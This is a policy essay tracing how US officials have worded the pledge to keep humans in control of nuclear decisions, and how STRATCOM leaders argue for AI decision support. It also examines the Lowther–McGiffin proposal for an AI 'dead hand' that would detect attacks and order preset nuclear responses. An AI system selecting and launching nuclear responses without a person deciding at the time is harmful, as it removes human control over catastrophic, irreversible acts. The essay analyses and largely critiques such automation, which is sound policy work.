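In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, Cotton brought back the full 2022 sentence word for word, including "in all cases," in his posture statement to the Senate. He put it in a passage on cyber security and AI, immediately after writing that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. The Pentagon had used the sentence in 2022 to reassure readers about accidental launch, but Cotton used it to set the limit on STRATCOM's plans for AI. He kept "the United States" as the subject, presenting the pledge as national policy and not merely his command's practice.

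Correll's March 2026 posture statement instead promises that AI "will not replace" human decision-making critical to "advising and executing" presidential directives.

| Date | Text | What humans keep | Where it applies | About AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | "Control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions concerning nuclear use | No |
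| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | A place "in the loop" | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | No |
| February 2023 | State Department draft declaration | "Control and involvement" | Same as the working paper | Yes |
| November 2023 | Final declaration | No nuclear clause | Military AI in general | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
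| March 2025 | Cotton's posture statement | A place "in the loop" | Same as the Nuclear Posture Review | Yes |
| March 2026 | Correll's posture statement | Decision-making that AI "will not replace" | Whatever is critical to "advising and executing" presidential directives | Yes |

### Whether the 2026 wording is narrower

Read strictly, Correll's wording is a much narrower promise. Informing a president includes supplying facts, for example that a satellite has detected 12 missiles rising from a particular field. The secretary of defense and the generals advise the president in the emergency conference once they have those facts. If the promise covers only advice, software could take over the warning that comes before it.

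The change from "actions" to "decision-making" also suggests a narrower pledge. Turning sensor readings into a missile track is an action, but few people would call it human decision-making, especially where machines already do it. A promise not to replace human decisions also covers only the work that humans do now, so it would not obviously apply to a task no person has ever performed, such as comparing a signal with millions of past recordings in a second.

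"Will not replace" may also permit a human on the loop, such as an officer who can only stop an automatic alert. The 2022 pledge rules this out if the alert is critical to informing the president, because the software sends it without waiting for the officer's approval. Under the 2026 wording, STRATCOM could argue that it had not replaced the officer, who was still at the console and able to decide.

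The same difficulty arises with a model that drafts strike options. If the model drafts 20 options and a planner reviews all of them, both wordings seem to allow it. If it discards 17 before the planner sees any, the 2022 pledge requires a person to approve that step, assuming the choice of options is critical to the president's decision. Under the 2026 wording, someone would first have to establish that discarding the 17 was human decision-making rather than sorting.

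Correll's version is broader in one respect. It covers presidential "directives," which need not concern starting or ending nuclear use, so the promise could also protect the human role in an order to disperse bombers or send more submarines to sea.

A simpler explanation is that Correll or his staff rewrote a familiar sentence. A posture statement is an annual summary covering topics from submarine construction to radio spectrum, and its drafters don't weigh each word as they would in a treaty. The new wording keeps the old structure, with "critical to," a verb for the work before the president's decision, and "executing" for the work after it. A command that wanted to free its warning systems from human control could have left out the first verb. Advising a president about an attack also requires telling the president what is happening.

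Correll also uses similar language when he speaks. GovCIO Media reported that he emphasised that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, so the phrase may just be how he puts the point. Small changes in wording can also happen by accident. Shanahan left out the word "human" when he quoted Cotton's statement that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making," even though his article argued for human control.

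I think the new wording is more likely a paraphrase than a change in policy, because there is no sign that the government announced a change, and a commander's testimony cannot amend national policy. But the strict reading still matters in practice, because a programme manager who looked up STRATCOM's latest public position would find a sentence that allows more automation than the one it paraphrases. The Senate or House could settle the question by asking Correll whether a human must still be in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, and whether that includes missile warning.

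### What the Trump administration has done with the pledge

Cotton's testimony is the best evidence that the pledge survived the change of administration, since he stated it as current US policy while serving under President Trump. Nobody has formally withdrawn the 2022 review, but this is weaker evidence because other parts of the review have lapsed without any formal replacement. For example, it cancelled a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, but Congress revived the programme in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024.

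On 17 March 2026, Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of war responsible for nuclear deterrence, called the same missile "essential" at a House hearing on strategic forces. In his statement, published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), he explained how nuclear posture should support the 2026 National Defense Strategy. He focused mostly on deterring China and Russia at the same time and on replacing ageing forces. He mentioned the strain of modernising nuclear command and control alongside the missiles, submarines and bombers, but did not mention AI, the human-control pledge or a new posture review.

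Kadlec said that nuclear strategy had for too long been a separate, "almost theological" enterprise, and that it should now be subordinate to the overall defence strategy. That may be a reason not to hold a separate posture review, though he did not draw that conclusion. In April, Gebara (2026), the Air Force general responsible for nuclear matters on its headquarters staff, likewise cited the defence strategy in support of a "robust and modern" deterrent and new command systems. Neither a call for modern equipment nor Kadlec's silence on the pledge shows whether software in that equipment must wait for a person's decision. A hearing on nuclear posture would have been as good an occasion to repeat the pledge in full as to announce that it had ended.

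The administration has explicitly replaced a different Biden policy, the national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024, known as NSM-25. The government issued a framework of rules with the memorandum, which prohibited any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, according to PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise with protection*. In June 2026, President Trump issued a new memorandum, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes as rescinding and replacing NSM-25.

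The prohibition in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which carried out a requirement of NSM-25, no longer has that memorandum's backing. The 2022 pledge predates NSM-25 by two years and does not depend on it. Congress has also written related language into law, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum.

Observers disagree about the direction of the new policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sees it as removing safeguards (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*), while Klare (2026) finds the administration more cautious than it was in early 2025 (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Both assess AI policy as a whole, so neither assessment shows what will happen to human control in nuclear command.

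Abroad, the administration has shown less interest in joint commitments. The United States endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" at the 2024 military AI summit in Seoul, but neither it nor China joined the next summit's declaration, according to the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. A researcher who advised on the process said the new text's more concrete policies had made some countries uncomfortable. Whether or not that was Washington's reason, its absence makes an early international agreement on what "in the loop" requires less likely. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for such agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

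## Strategic Command's case for AI that informs and humans who decide

STRATCOM's two most recent commanders have both argued for more AI while promising human control. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command from December 2022 to December 2025, said his staff received more data than they could use. He wanted software to sort it and help planners prepare options sooner, with people still deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. He made this case in speeches and testimony over about a year, and became more specific after the public reacted badly to one speech. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, holds much the same view and in March 2026 called AI "now integral" to the command's mission.

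### Before the October speech

AI was not part of the case Cotton made to Congress in early 2024. In *Statement of Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2024) wrote of "safely integrating new technologies" into NC3 but did not say which ones. The equipment he named was mostly satellites, airborne command posts and the networks that carry orders to the forces.

Cotton had a chance to say more at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2024), when Senator Deb Fischer asked how STRATCOM was bringing new technologies into NC3. He replied that the existing system had to be able to "fight through" first, and then described his medium-term plans, a closer relationship with the Pentagon's research office and new milestones for the armed services. Nobody mentioned AI. The senators went into a closed session afterwards, and Cotton had briefed some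 of them on NC3 earlier that week, so they may have discussed AI in private.

He did discuss AI with reporters on 13 August, during STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said that AI and machine learning could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data. He also said that visitors to his headquarters "will not see a WOPR there," referring to the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

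Cotton also did not want a WOPR making decisions about conventional weapons, at least without humans in the loop. This goes further than the human-control pledge, which covers only nuclear decisions. His reason was a lack of understanding of what such a machine's decision would do in a conflict, though he did not make clear whether he meant the machine's understanding or people's. He hoped that adversaries agreed. China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at talks in Geneva that May, the newspaper reported. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed on human control three months after Cotton's briefing.

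### The October 2024 speech

On 27 October Cotton gave a keynote in Omaha at the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System conference (DoDIIS), where military leaders meet information technology specialists. He said that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" so that leaders could respond to "complex, time sensitive scenarios," according to 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*. Decision support is software that gathers, filters or analyses information, or drafts options, for a person who then decides. The tools Cotton described would therefore bear more directly on the president's decision than a better radio or a faster data link would.

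Cotton said AI would improve decision-making, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) also quotes him giving an unusual reason for keeping a human decision in the loop, to "maximize the adoption of these capabilities" and keep an edge over adversaries. General Hyten, who held Cotton's post until 2019, had wanted people in the loop to check for mistakes. Cotton presumably meant that officers would accept the new tools more readily if a person kept the final say. On its own, that would be a weak basis for human control, because it would no longer apply once officers trusted the software enough to do without the person. Cotton gave a stronger reason the following March, when he told the Senate that authority and accountability belong to humans.

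Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reported that Cotton also said in the speech that superior information technology would deter adversaries from attacking by creating uncertainty in their calculations. He thought that the United States was ahead in AI and had to extend its lead. An enemy that doubts it can cut the president off from US forces has less reason to try. But an enemy that suspects American software can find its hidden missiles may put them on higher alert or plan to fire them earlier. Cotton did not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty, and only the first clearly makes a crisis safer.

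Much of what he told the conference concerned data. He wanted STRATCOM to treat its data as a "communal asset," and admitted that it had "a long way to go" in combining it because of incompatible formats and slow timelines. A model that compares satellite images with reports on submarine movements is of little use if each set sits in a separate system in a different format. He described working on the data first and AI afterwards, which suggests that some of the tools were further off than the headlines implied.

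According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Cotton also called for research on the risks that the effects of AI models might cascade, that the models might behave unexpectedly, and that AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly. A cascade might start if one model mislabelled a truck as a missile launcher and a second model used the incorrect label to estimate an enemy's readiness.

Cotton deserves credit for raising the indirect route in a speech promoting the technology, a year before Shanahan warned of it. He did not say whether STRATCOM would wait for the research before using the decision-support tools it was already developing.

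### The reaction and Cotton's reply

The speech drew headlines and some criticism on social media, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024). Cotton later said he had read one reaction along the lines of "Cotton just wants AI to make the decision."

404 Media's reporter accepted that Cotton wanted a human to decide but found the speech too vague to judge. Much of nuclear command is secret, and "AI" is a marketing term for many kinds of system, so the public had little way of knowing what STRATCOM was building.

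Alex Wellerstein, an expert on nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told 404 Media that Cotton was plainly talking about systems that analyse and provide information, not systems that launch missiles. He suggested replacing "AI" with "computer analysis" in Cotton's sentences, which makes them sound mundane. Few people would be surprised to learn that an algorithm searches satellite data for missile launches and predicts where the missiles will land. Wellerstein did not think building the algorithm with machine learning would necessarily make it more frightening.

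Wellerstein was more concerned about what happens after a mistake. In past false alarms, people knew the machines were fallible and could later trace an error to a specific cause, such as a broken chip or light bouncing off clouds. They used that knowledge to interpret the next odd reading. Machine learning makes this harder, because an engineer may be able to describe a model's typical errors without fully understanding why they occur. He hoped for rigorous testing and wanted both operators and decision-makers to become very familiar with the errors.

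Cotton responded to the claim that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision on 19 November at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024) quotes him as saying, "that's absolutely not what I said." He was right, because he had explicitly ruled out AI making the decision in October, and the trade press had reported it.

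But this answered only the crudest criticism, that Cotton wanted a machine to launch missiles. Neither 404 Media nor Wellerstein had said that. They wanted to know what the software would do and how anyone would catch its errors. At CSIS, Cotton partly answered the first question by giving examples, but he said very little about the second.

He also brought up WOPR again and said that STRATCOM would never have one. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended. In the film, well before WOPR tries to launch anything, it fills the screens at NORAD with a simulated Soviet attack, and the officers believe it and prepare to retaliate. Cotton's denial covers a machine that controls the weapons but not one that misinforms the people who control them, which is the danger most relevant to decision support.

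### Minutes instead of hours

At CSIS, Cotton said he wanted AI for "not decision-making, but planning efforts, efficiencies." He joked that if STRATCOM couldn't use it for that, it might as well leave its headquarters for a building with rotary phones. He specifically mentioned using AI to handle intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance products and to track the status of his own forces. He also wanted to feed validated data to his planners.

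To illustrate the benefit, Cotton described a president telling the STRATCOM commander what he wants done. At present, he suggested, the commander might have to answer, "I'll get back to you in a couple of hours." Cotton would much rather ask for "a couple of minutes" and come back with some options.

The example only makes sense if the president wants an option that is not already in the book of prepared war plans. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles would probably choose from the book, because a new option would take two hours to draft. If STRATCOM could draft one in two minutes, it might still add it to the list, but the president would have to absorb it along with everything else, and nobody would have long to check it.

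The gain is easier to see in a slower crisis. Suppose a president has a day to decide and wants to know how leaving out one target near a city would change a plan. Cutting the wait for each answer from two hours to two minutes would let the president ask dozens of such questions instead of a few. The president might then find a less destructive option, or conclude that none was acceptable.

Whether that would be safe depends on how officers spend the two hours now, which Cotton did not explain. If they spend most of the time finding out which submarines are in range and which bombers are ready, software could do the work faster and a person could check the answer against the record. If they spend it debating how an enemy would react to each option, saving the time would mean skipping the debate. The two tasks he named suggest that he was mainly thinking of the first kind, though "planning"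 covers both.

Planning and decision-making also overlap more than Cotton's contrast suggests. If planning software cut a long list of possible strikes to a few, it would determine most of the president's options.

Wellerstein's substitution is also useful here. An up-to-date database could probably keep track of which bombers are ready. STRATCOM might save much of the same time without machine learning by fixing the incompatible formats that Cotton complained about in October. Intelligence imagery is different because a database cannot determine whether a shape under a net is a missile launcher.

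### How well the argument holds up

Cotton never set out his whole argument in one place, but its parts are consistent. It starts from the premise that his staff had more data than they could process. He said at CSIS that AI could preserve "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor."

The case is strongest for data that nobody reads, because the alternative to imperfect software is no analysis. If a model flags 50 satellite images out of 100,000, an analyst can look at the 50 and throw out the mistakes. The model will miss some important images, but nobody was looking at those before either. The argument fails if commanders treat an unflagged image as evidence that nothing is there, or if they move analysts to other jobs because the software seems to work well enough. Then the model can miss things that a person used to check for.

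Cotton's second concern was that threats were arriving faster and from more directions. He told the Senate in his March 2025 statement that North Korea's shift to solid-fuel missiles lets it launch with "much less warning than before." Crews do not have to fuel these missiles before launch, so satellites have fewer preparations to spot. He also cited Russian hypersonic weapons, a future Russian missile able to attack from a partial orbit, and the possibility of fighting two nuclear-armed opponents at once.

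North Korea's solid-fuel missiles are a good reason to have software watch imagery continuously, since a person who checks a site twice a day could easily miss the short launch preparations. Faster attacks are a weaker reason to have AI draft options, because they reduce the time to notice errors in a plan as well as the time to write one.

He also cited the age of the equipment. At CSIS he compared American nuclear systems to a 1960s car, whose owner has to replace and adjust parts by hand, while a modern car can diagnose many of its own faults. He said the old systems still work but place a heavy burden on the people who maintain them. He recalled that it had been hard to persuade others to replace an NC3 system that still worked.

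Age is a much better reason to replace equipment than to put AI in it. A new transmitter can report a failing part with a simple rule, such as an alert when the temperature passes a set limit. But the replacement programme affects how easily AI could be added later, because old equipment may produce no digital record for a model to learn from, and a sealed design may be hard to update. Cotton told senators in February 2024 that he wanted modular systems, which engineers can change piece by piece. Modularity would let STRATCOM add machine learning to a system after testing it, or remove it if it failed, so even someone who opposed AI in nuclear command could reasonably support modular design.

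### The March 2025 testimony

Cotton's 2025 posture statement was the first of the two to put AI in a heading, above a passage that also covered cyber security. He called for "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning to improve awareness of activity on NC3 networks and speed up the response to intrusions, and he described a cyber-monitoring pilot that Congress had ordered. He then promised more broadly that AI would enable and accelerate human decisions, and gave the full human-control pledge.

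The sharp contrast with 2024 may reflect a change in what Cotton told Congress more than a change in his plans. He had been talking to reporters about AI since August, and the reaction to the October speech had given him a reason to put the limits in writing. The Biden–Xi understanding and a new AI provision in the annual defence act had also made the subject harder to leave out.

Other parts of the statement suggest that AI was still at an early stage. Cotton wrote that a gap still had to be bridged before nuclear systems could adopt it. He reported that STRATCOM had published three documents setting out the capabilities the next NC3 system needs, and expected to publish six more that fiscal year. These documents begin the process by which the services design and buy equipment. He described their subjects as interoperability, adaptability and assured command and control, and did not mention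 AI. In his opening remarks at the hearing, he described the threats and asked for steady funding for new missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3, again without mentioning AI (U.S. Strategic Command, 2025).

Cotton also told the Senate that STRATCOM needed data scientists who knew AI and could work on systems at several levels of secrecy. In October he had said that integrating AI was more complex than adopting earlier technologies, and that the government could not match industry salaries. He hoped the work itself would persuade specialists to stay. A shortage of specialists slows development, but it may do more harm to testing. A command can buy a finished model from a contractor, but it still needs its own experts to find out where the model fails.

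### Correll and "now integral"

Correll took over on 5 December 2025, according to a photo caption republished by the Association of Air Force Missileers. At his nomination hearing five weeks earlier, the presiding senator told him that the next commander would need to continue Cotton's roadmap for NC3 technology (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). Cotton had divided the roadmap into what the system needed immediately, what it needed within five years and what could come later, so that each service could tell which budget should pay for what.

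Correll's March 2026 posture statement goes further than Cotton's from a year earlier. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM "will use" AI, and Correll wrote that AI was "now integral" to the mission. Read literally, the two statements mean that the command went from intending to use AI to depending on it in 12 months.

The phrase does not show that AI has entered NC3 equipment. STRATCOM's mission also includes operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, conventional long-range strikes and the assessment of missile threats, and its headquarters produces much ordinary staff work. If analysts used a language model every day to summarise reports, Correll could fairly call AI integral even if no nuclear system contained any. His other remarks fit this reading. According to GovCIO Media, he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating and deploying new technologies, that programmes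 often failed to mature, and that intelligence data remained stuck in separate agencies and commands. In 2024, Cotton had also complained about scattered data.

Cotton mostly wanted software to get through data that his staff had no time to read. Correll went further, saying that AI could help spot patterns that leaders may have missed and could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would see them.

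The two uses need different kinds of checking. If software picks out an image that nobody had time to examine, an analyst can examine it and agree or disagree. If it detects a pattern across thousands of reports that is too faint for analysts to see yet, they may have nothing to examine. They can check how often the model's earlier warnings were right, but almost no such record exists for preparations for a nuclear attack. A commander would have to either act on a warning that nobody could confirm or lose the head start by waiting until people could see the signs for themselves. Correll's promise that AI will not replace human decision-making leaves that difficult choice to the commander.

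### What Cotton left open

Cotton used "AI" for uses ranging from cyber monitoring to support for planners, and in these speeches and statements he never said whether he meant classifiers, language models or software agents. The difference matters for each of his examples. Testers can count the errors of a classifier that labels aircraft in satellite images. A language model that summarises intelligence for planners might leave out the one report that contradicts the rest, and a tester would have to read all the reports to notice the omission.

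Cotton said even less about testing. Kari Bingen, who interviewed him at CSIS, suggested that STRATCOM would have to meet a higher standard than other commands, and asked about the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, including legal and ethical questions and testing. He replied that STRATCOM was "running in line with that" and added that he was probably one of the first combatant commanders to write an authoritative document on the "do's and don'ts" of AI in his command.

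Such a document could answer many of the critics' questions. It might bar language models from attack assessment or require planners to mark any option written with software's help. Cotton did not tell the audience what it contained. He didn't give an acceptable error rate, name anyone who could stop a system from entering service, or say what officers should do when they disagreed with the software. Secrecy explains some of this, since an enemy who knew how a warning model worked could try to fool it, but it is a poor reason to withhold the rules on who approves a system and how people must check it.

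### How far this departs from 2019

Cotton continued STRATCOM's policy, which already favoured a supporting role for AI under Hyten, and explained it to a larger audience. In 2019, Shanahan had named nuclear command as the one area where he hesitated to use AI. Much of the apparent reversal between him and Cotton comes from comparing two different offices, since Shanahan's had no part in modernising NC3.

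Shanahan and Cotton were also often answering different questions. Shanahan most firmly rejected a proposal for an automated nuclear response, and Cotton rejected that idea just as firmly. Cotton talked about tracking the status of his forces, which Shanahan had not addressed.

Shanahan and Cotton do differ on decision support. Shanahan wanted long testing first, apparently even for software that only assists people. Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was already developing such tools. STRATCOM's ambitions had also grown. In 2019 its NC3 centre talked about moving information between people and weapon systems, whereas Cotton wanted AI to help prepare the options a president would choose from.

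Technical progress explains some of this. AI models can do much more than they could in 2019, so Shanahan's remark that the technology was immature carries less weight now. But in September 2025 he still thought the best models were unfit for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Intelligence was one of the two tasks Cotton had singled out at CSIS. Models may have become more reliable since then, but a more capable model's reasoning is not necessarily easier to inspect.

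How serious the disagreement is depends on what STRATCOM means by intelligence work. Shanahan might accept a model that picks out images for an analyst to examine, because the analyst can look at the same images. He would almost certainly object to using a model to assess for a president's advisers whether an enemy leader was bluffing, and Cotton's words allow for both uses.

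## The case for automating a nuclear response

Shanahan and Cotton both ruled out an automated nuclear response, but two specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have defended the idea. In August 2019 they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president too little time to answer an attack, and that the United States might therefore need an AI system to carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. No serving US official appears to have publicly endorsed this, but officials cite the same shortage of time when they ask for AI that only assists.

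### What Lowther and McGiffin proposed

War on the Rocks published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, and Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, reposted it. The repost was not an endorsement, and Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their views were not those of the Defense Department. Both knew the subject well. Lowther taught courses on NC3 for the Air Force, and McGiffin, a retired colonel with 17 years in the nuclear enterprise, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

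Lowther and McGiffin thought that faster attacks could change the usual order of detect, decide, direct. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, pick a response from the approved options and send the order to the forces. A president might, for example, approve one response to a single missile heading for a bomber base and another to 200 missiles heading for the silos, and the software would determine which attack was under way. Lowther (2019) called the new sequence "decide-detect-direct" in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

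Under this arrangement, a president would approve a launch rule for imagined attacks, knowing nothing about the real one, and software would judge whether the real attack fitted the rule. A supporter could say that a human still decides, since no missile would fly unless a president had approved the rule behind it. The 2022 human-control pledge rules out this arrangement. The narrower Biden–Xi understanding might not, since a determined lawyer could argue that a president who wrote the rules had kept control of the decision. As far as a speaker on a Lawfare podcast knew, President Trump had not rescinded that understanding.

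The article is more tentative than its title. It offers three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; a policy of striking first if an enemy appears to be preparing an attack; and placing US missiles close enough to rivals to frighten them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the choice among these was "not our primary concern," and that AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree." Lowther later complained that critics had attacked a straw man. That is partly fair, but he and McGiffin did write that an automated system "may be necessary," and in March 2024 they published a sequel in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

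### Time, decapitation and certainty

Lowther and McGiffin's first argument is that warning time is shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach their targets, and missiles cut that to about half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and take indirect routes that radar may miss.

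The six-minute figure applies only to a missile fired from a ship, submarine or aircraft near the coast, because a missile at Mach 5 covers 500 to 600 kilometres in six minutes. It could reach Washington in that time but not the missile fields of the northern plains. The greater danger is therefore that the United States would lose the person who can order the use of its nuclear weapons, rather than the weapons themselves.

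The second premise is the fear of a "decapitation" strike that kills the leadership or cuts its communications. Lowther and McGiffin distinguish a "thick line" of peacetime communications from a "thin line" meant to survive an attack. Lowther feared that both could fail before a president had assessed the attack, reviewed the options and given an order.

The third premise is that deterrence depends on what the enemy expects. If Russian leaders thought they could prevent retaliation by killing the president quickly, they might be tempted to try it in a desperate crisis. If retaliation were automatic, killing the president would not prevent it. An article in War on the Rocks traces this reasoning to the strategist Thomas Schelling's "little black box," a device that launches by itself under known conditions. The more automatic the device, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions."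 In its strongest form, the argument is that an automatic response nobody could stop would deter the attack and so never be used.

Stealthy missiles support the case for automation less than they seem to. Automation speeds up the decision and the order, but a stealthy missile shortens the warning time by delaying detection, and software cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. If a radar picked up such a missile two minutes before impact, an automated system could use those two minutes, but it would be selecting a nuclear response based on one faint track.

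### How the Soviet system differed

The Soviet Union also feared decapitation, but the system it built in response, Dead Hand (formally called Perimeter), was more cautious. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked for a working link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) says that three officers there would launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) reports that, according to Russian media, the system still exists and uses some form of AI.

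Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that did "far more" than Perimeter, one that would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. It would lack Perimeter's best protections against a false alarm, which were waiting for a nuclear explosion and leaving the final decision to an officer in a bunker. A flock of birds can look like a missile on radar, but several kinds of sensor are unlikely to falsely detect a nuclear explosion at the same time.

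The two designs also put opposite pressures on a leader. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait out a doubtful warning because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. The American proposal would commit the country to launching on warning, before anyone knew whether the warning was true. If the main concern is decapitation, a system like Perimeter would address it with much less risk. It would not protect missiles in silos from a first strike, but submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

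### O'Brien's reply

Submarines are central to the best-known rebuttal, *Whither Skynet?*, which Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, published that September (O'Brien, 2019). O'Brien wanted AI software to connect related pieces of intelligence at once, but he wanted people to decide what to do about them. His example was the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that US intelligence photographed in 1962 at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and again unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

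O'Brien denied that the new weapons had changed much. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time. This is right about the total flight, but a low-flying glider also stays below a radar's horizon for longer, which would delay radar confirmation of a satellite's warning. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can attack ports but cannot get near STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines are a real danger, but O'Brien noted that the Soviet Union could have attacked that way with dozens of submarines, and that the United States had coped by spreading its leaders among several sites.

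Even if warning time collapsed, the United States could still retaliate, because some of its ballistic missile submarines are always at sea and an attacker cannot count on finding them. Horowitz told Field in August 2019 that a country with a secure second strike can absorb changes in speed because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on a second strike means accepting the deaths from the first. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either, unless it destroyed missiles that the enemy had not yet fired. Its advantage has to come from deterring the attack, and the submarines already provide most of that deterrence.

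Submarines protect the weapons but not the person who gives the order, so they do not entirely solve the problem of decapitation. This is the strongest part of Lowther and McGiffin's case. In response, O'Brien suggested more mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or a "letter of last resort," such as Britain uses, which a submarine commander opens if the government has been destroyed. Like the automated system, the letter contains a decision that a leader made in advance, but a person reads it after the attack and has time to confirm that the attack happened.

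O'Brien's other main argument was that an automated system could make mistakes because it would have to judge an attack from corrupted and missing information. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the computer that beat every human at the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. AI handles ambiguous information far better now than in 2019, but deliberate deception remains a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes making AI resist manipulated inputs as historically very difficult.

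Lowther replied that people also make mistakes, from stress, bias and groupthink, and that the United States has avoided disaster by relying on layers of security, not on perfect individuals. AI would need the same layers. He was right that critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. But layers take time, which he argues a president will not have. Automatic checks would be quick, but a single deception might fool all of them.

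The system would help only if an enemy was ready to attack, believed it could stop the president from ordering retaliation, and was not already deterred by the submarines. But it could launch by mistake on any day it was switched on. If the chance of that were one in 1,000 each year, the chance over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The risk grows if rivals automate as well. Klare describes a possible "flash war," in which each country's software classifies the other's precautions as preparations to attack and triggers more precautions in response.

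### Whether an automatic threat is more believable

Lowther and McGiffin assumed that an automatic response would deter better, and for years there was hardly any evidence either way. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea in three survey experiments, which focused more on aggression than defence. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take the consequences into account. Handing the decision to a computer can therefore make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

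The participants, all British, read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In it, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Putin would make the final decision in one version, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

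The first study divided 800 members of the public between the two versions. The second repeated this with about 1,060 people and milder wording that omitted the sentence saying a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

| Sample | Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to back down | Expected risk of accidental use |
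| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher: 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both versions) | Higher: support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

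The results for MPs matter most because MPs are closer to the people a real threat would target. Oddly, they were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think it was more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study did not test either explanation.

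The effect on MPs also looks smaller on a finer scale. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that the 9-point drop amounts to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It also includes a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Making the nuclear threat explicit accounted for 4.2 points of the 4.8-point increase, and a leader can do that without building an automated system.

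The scenario also assured participants that the system was real and switched on, an assurance no real government would have. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a real government would have trouble proving this. No country would hand over its source code, and if automation brings an advantage, leaders have a reason to bluff about it. They argue that even a doubtful claim might frighten an opponent, but their experiments did not test different levels of doubt.

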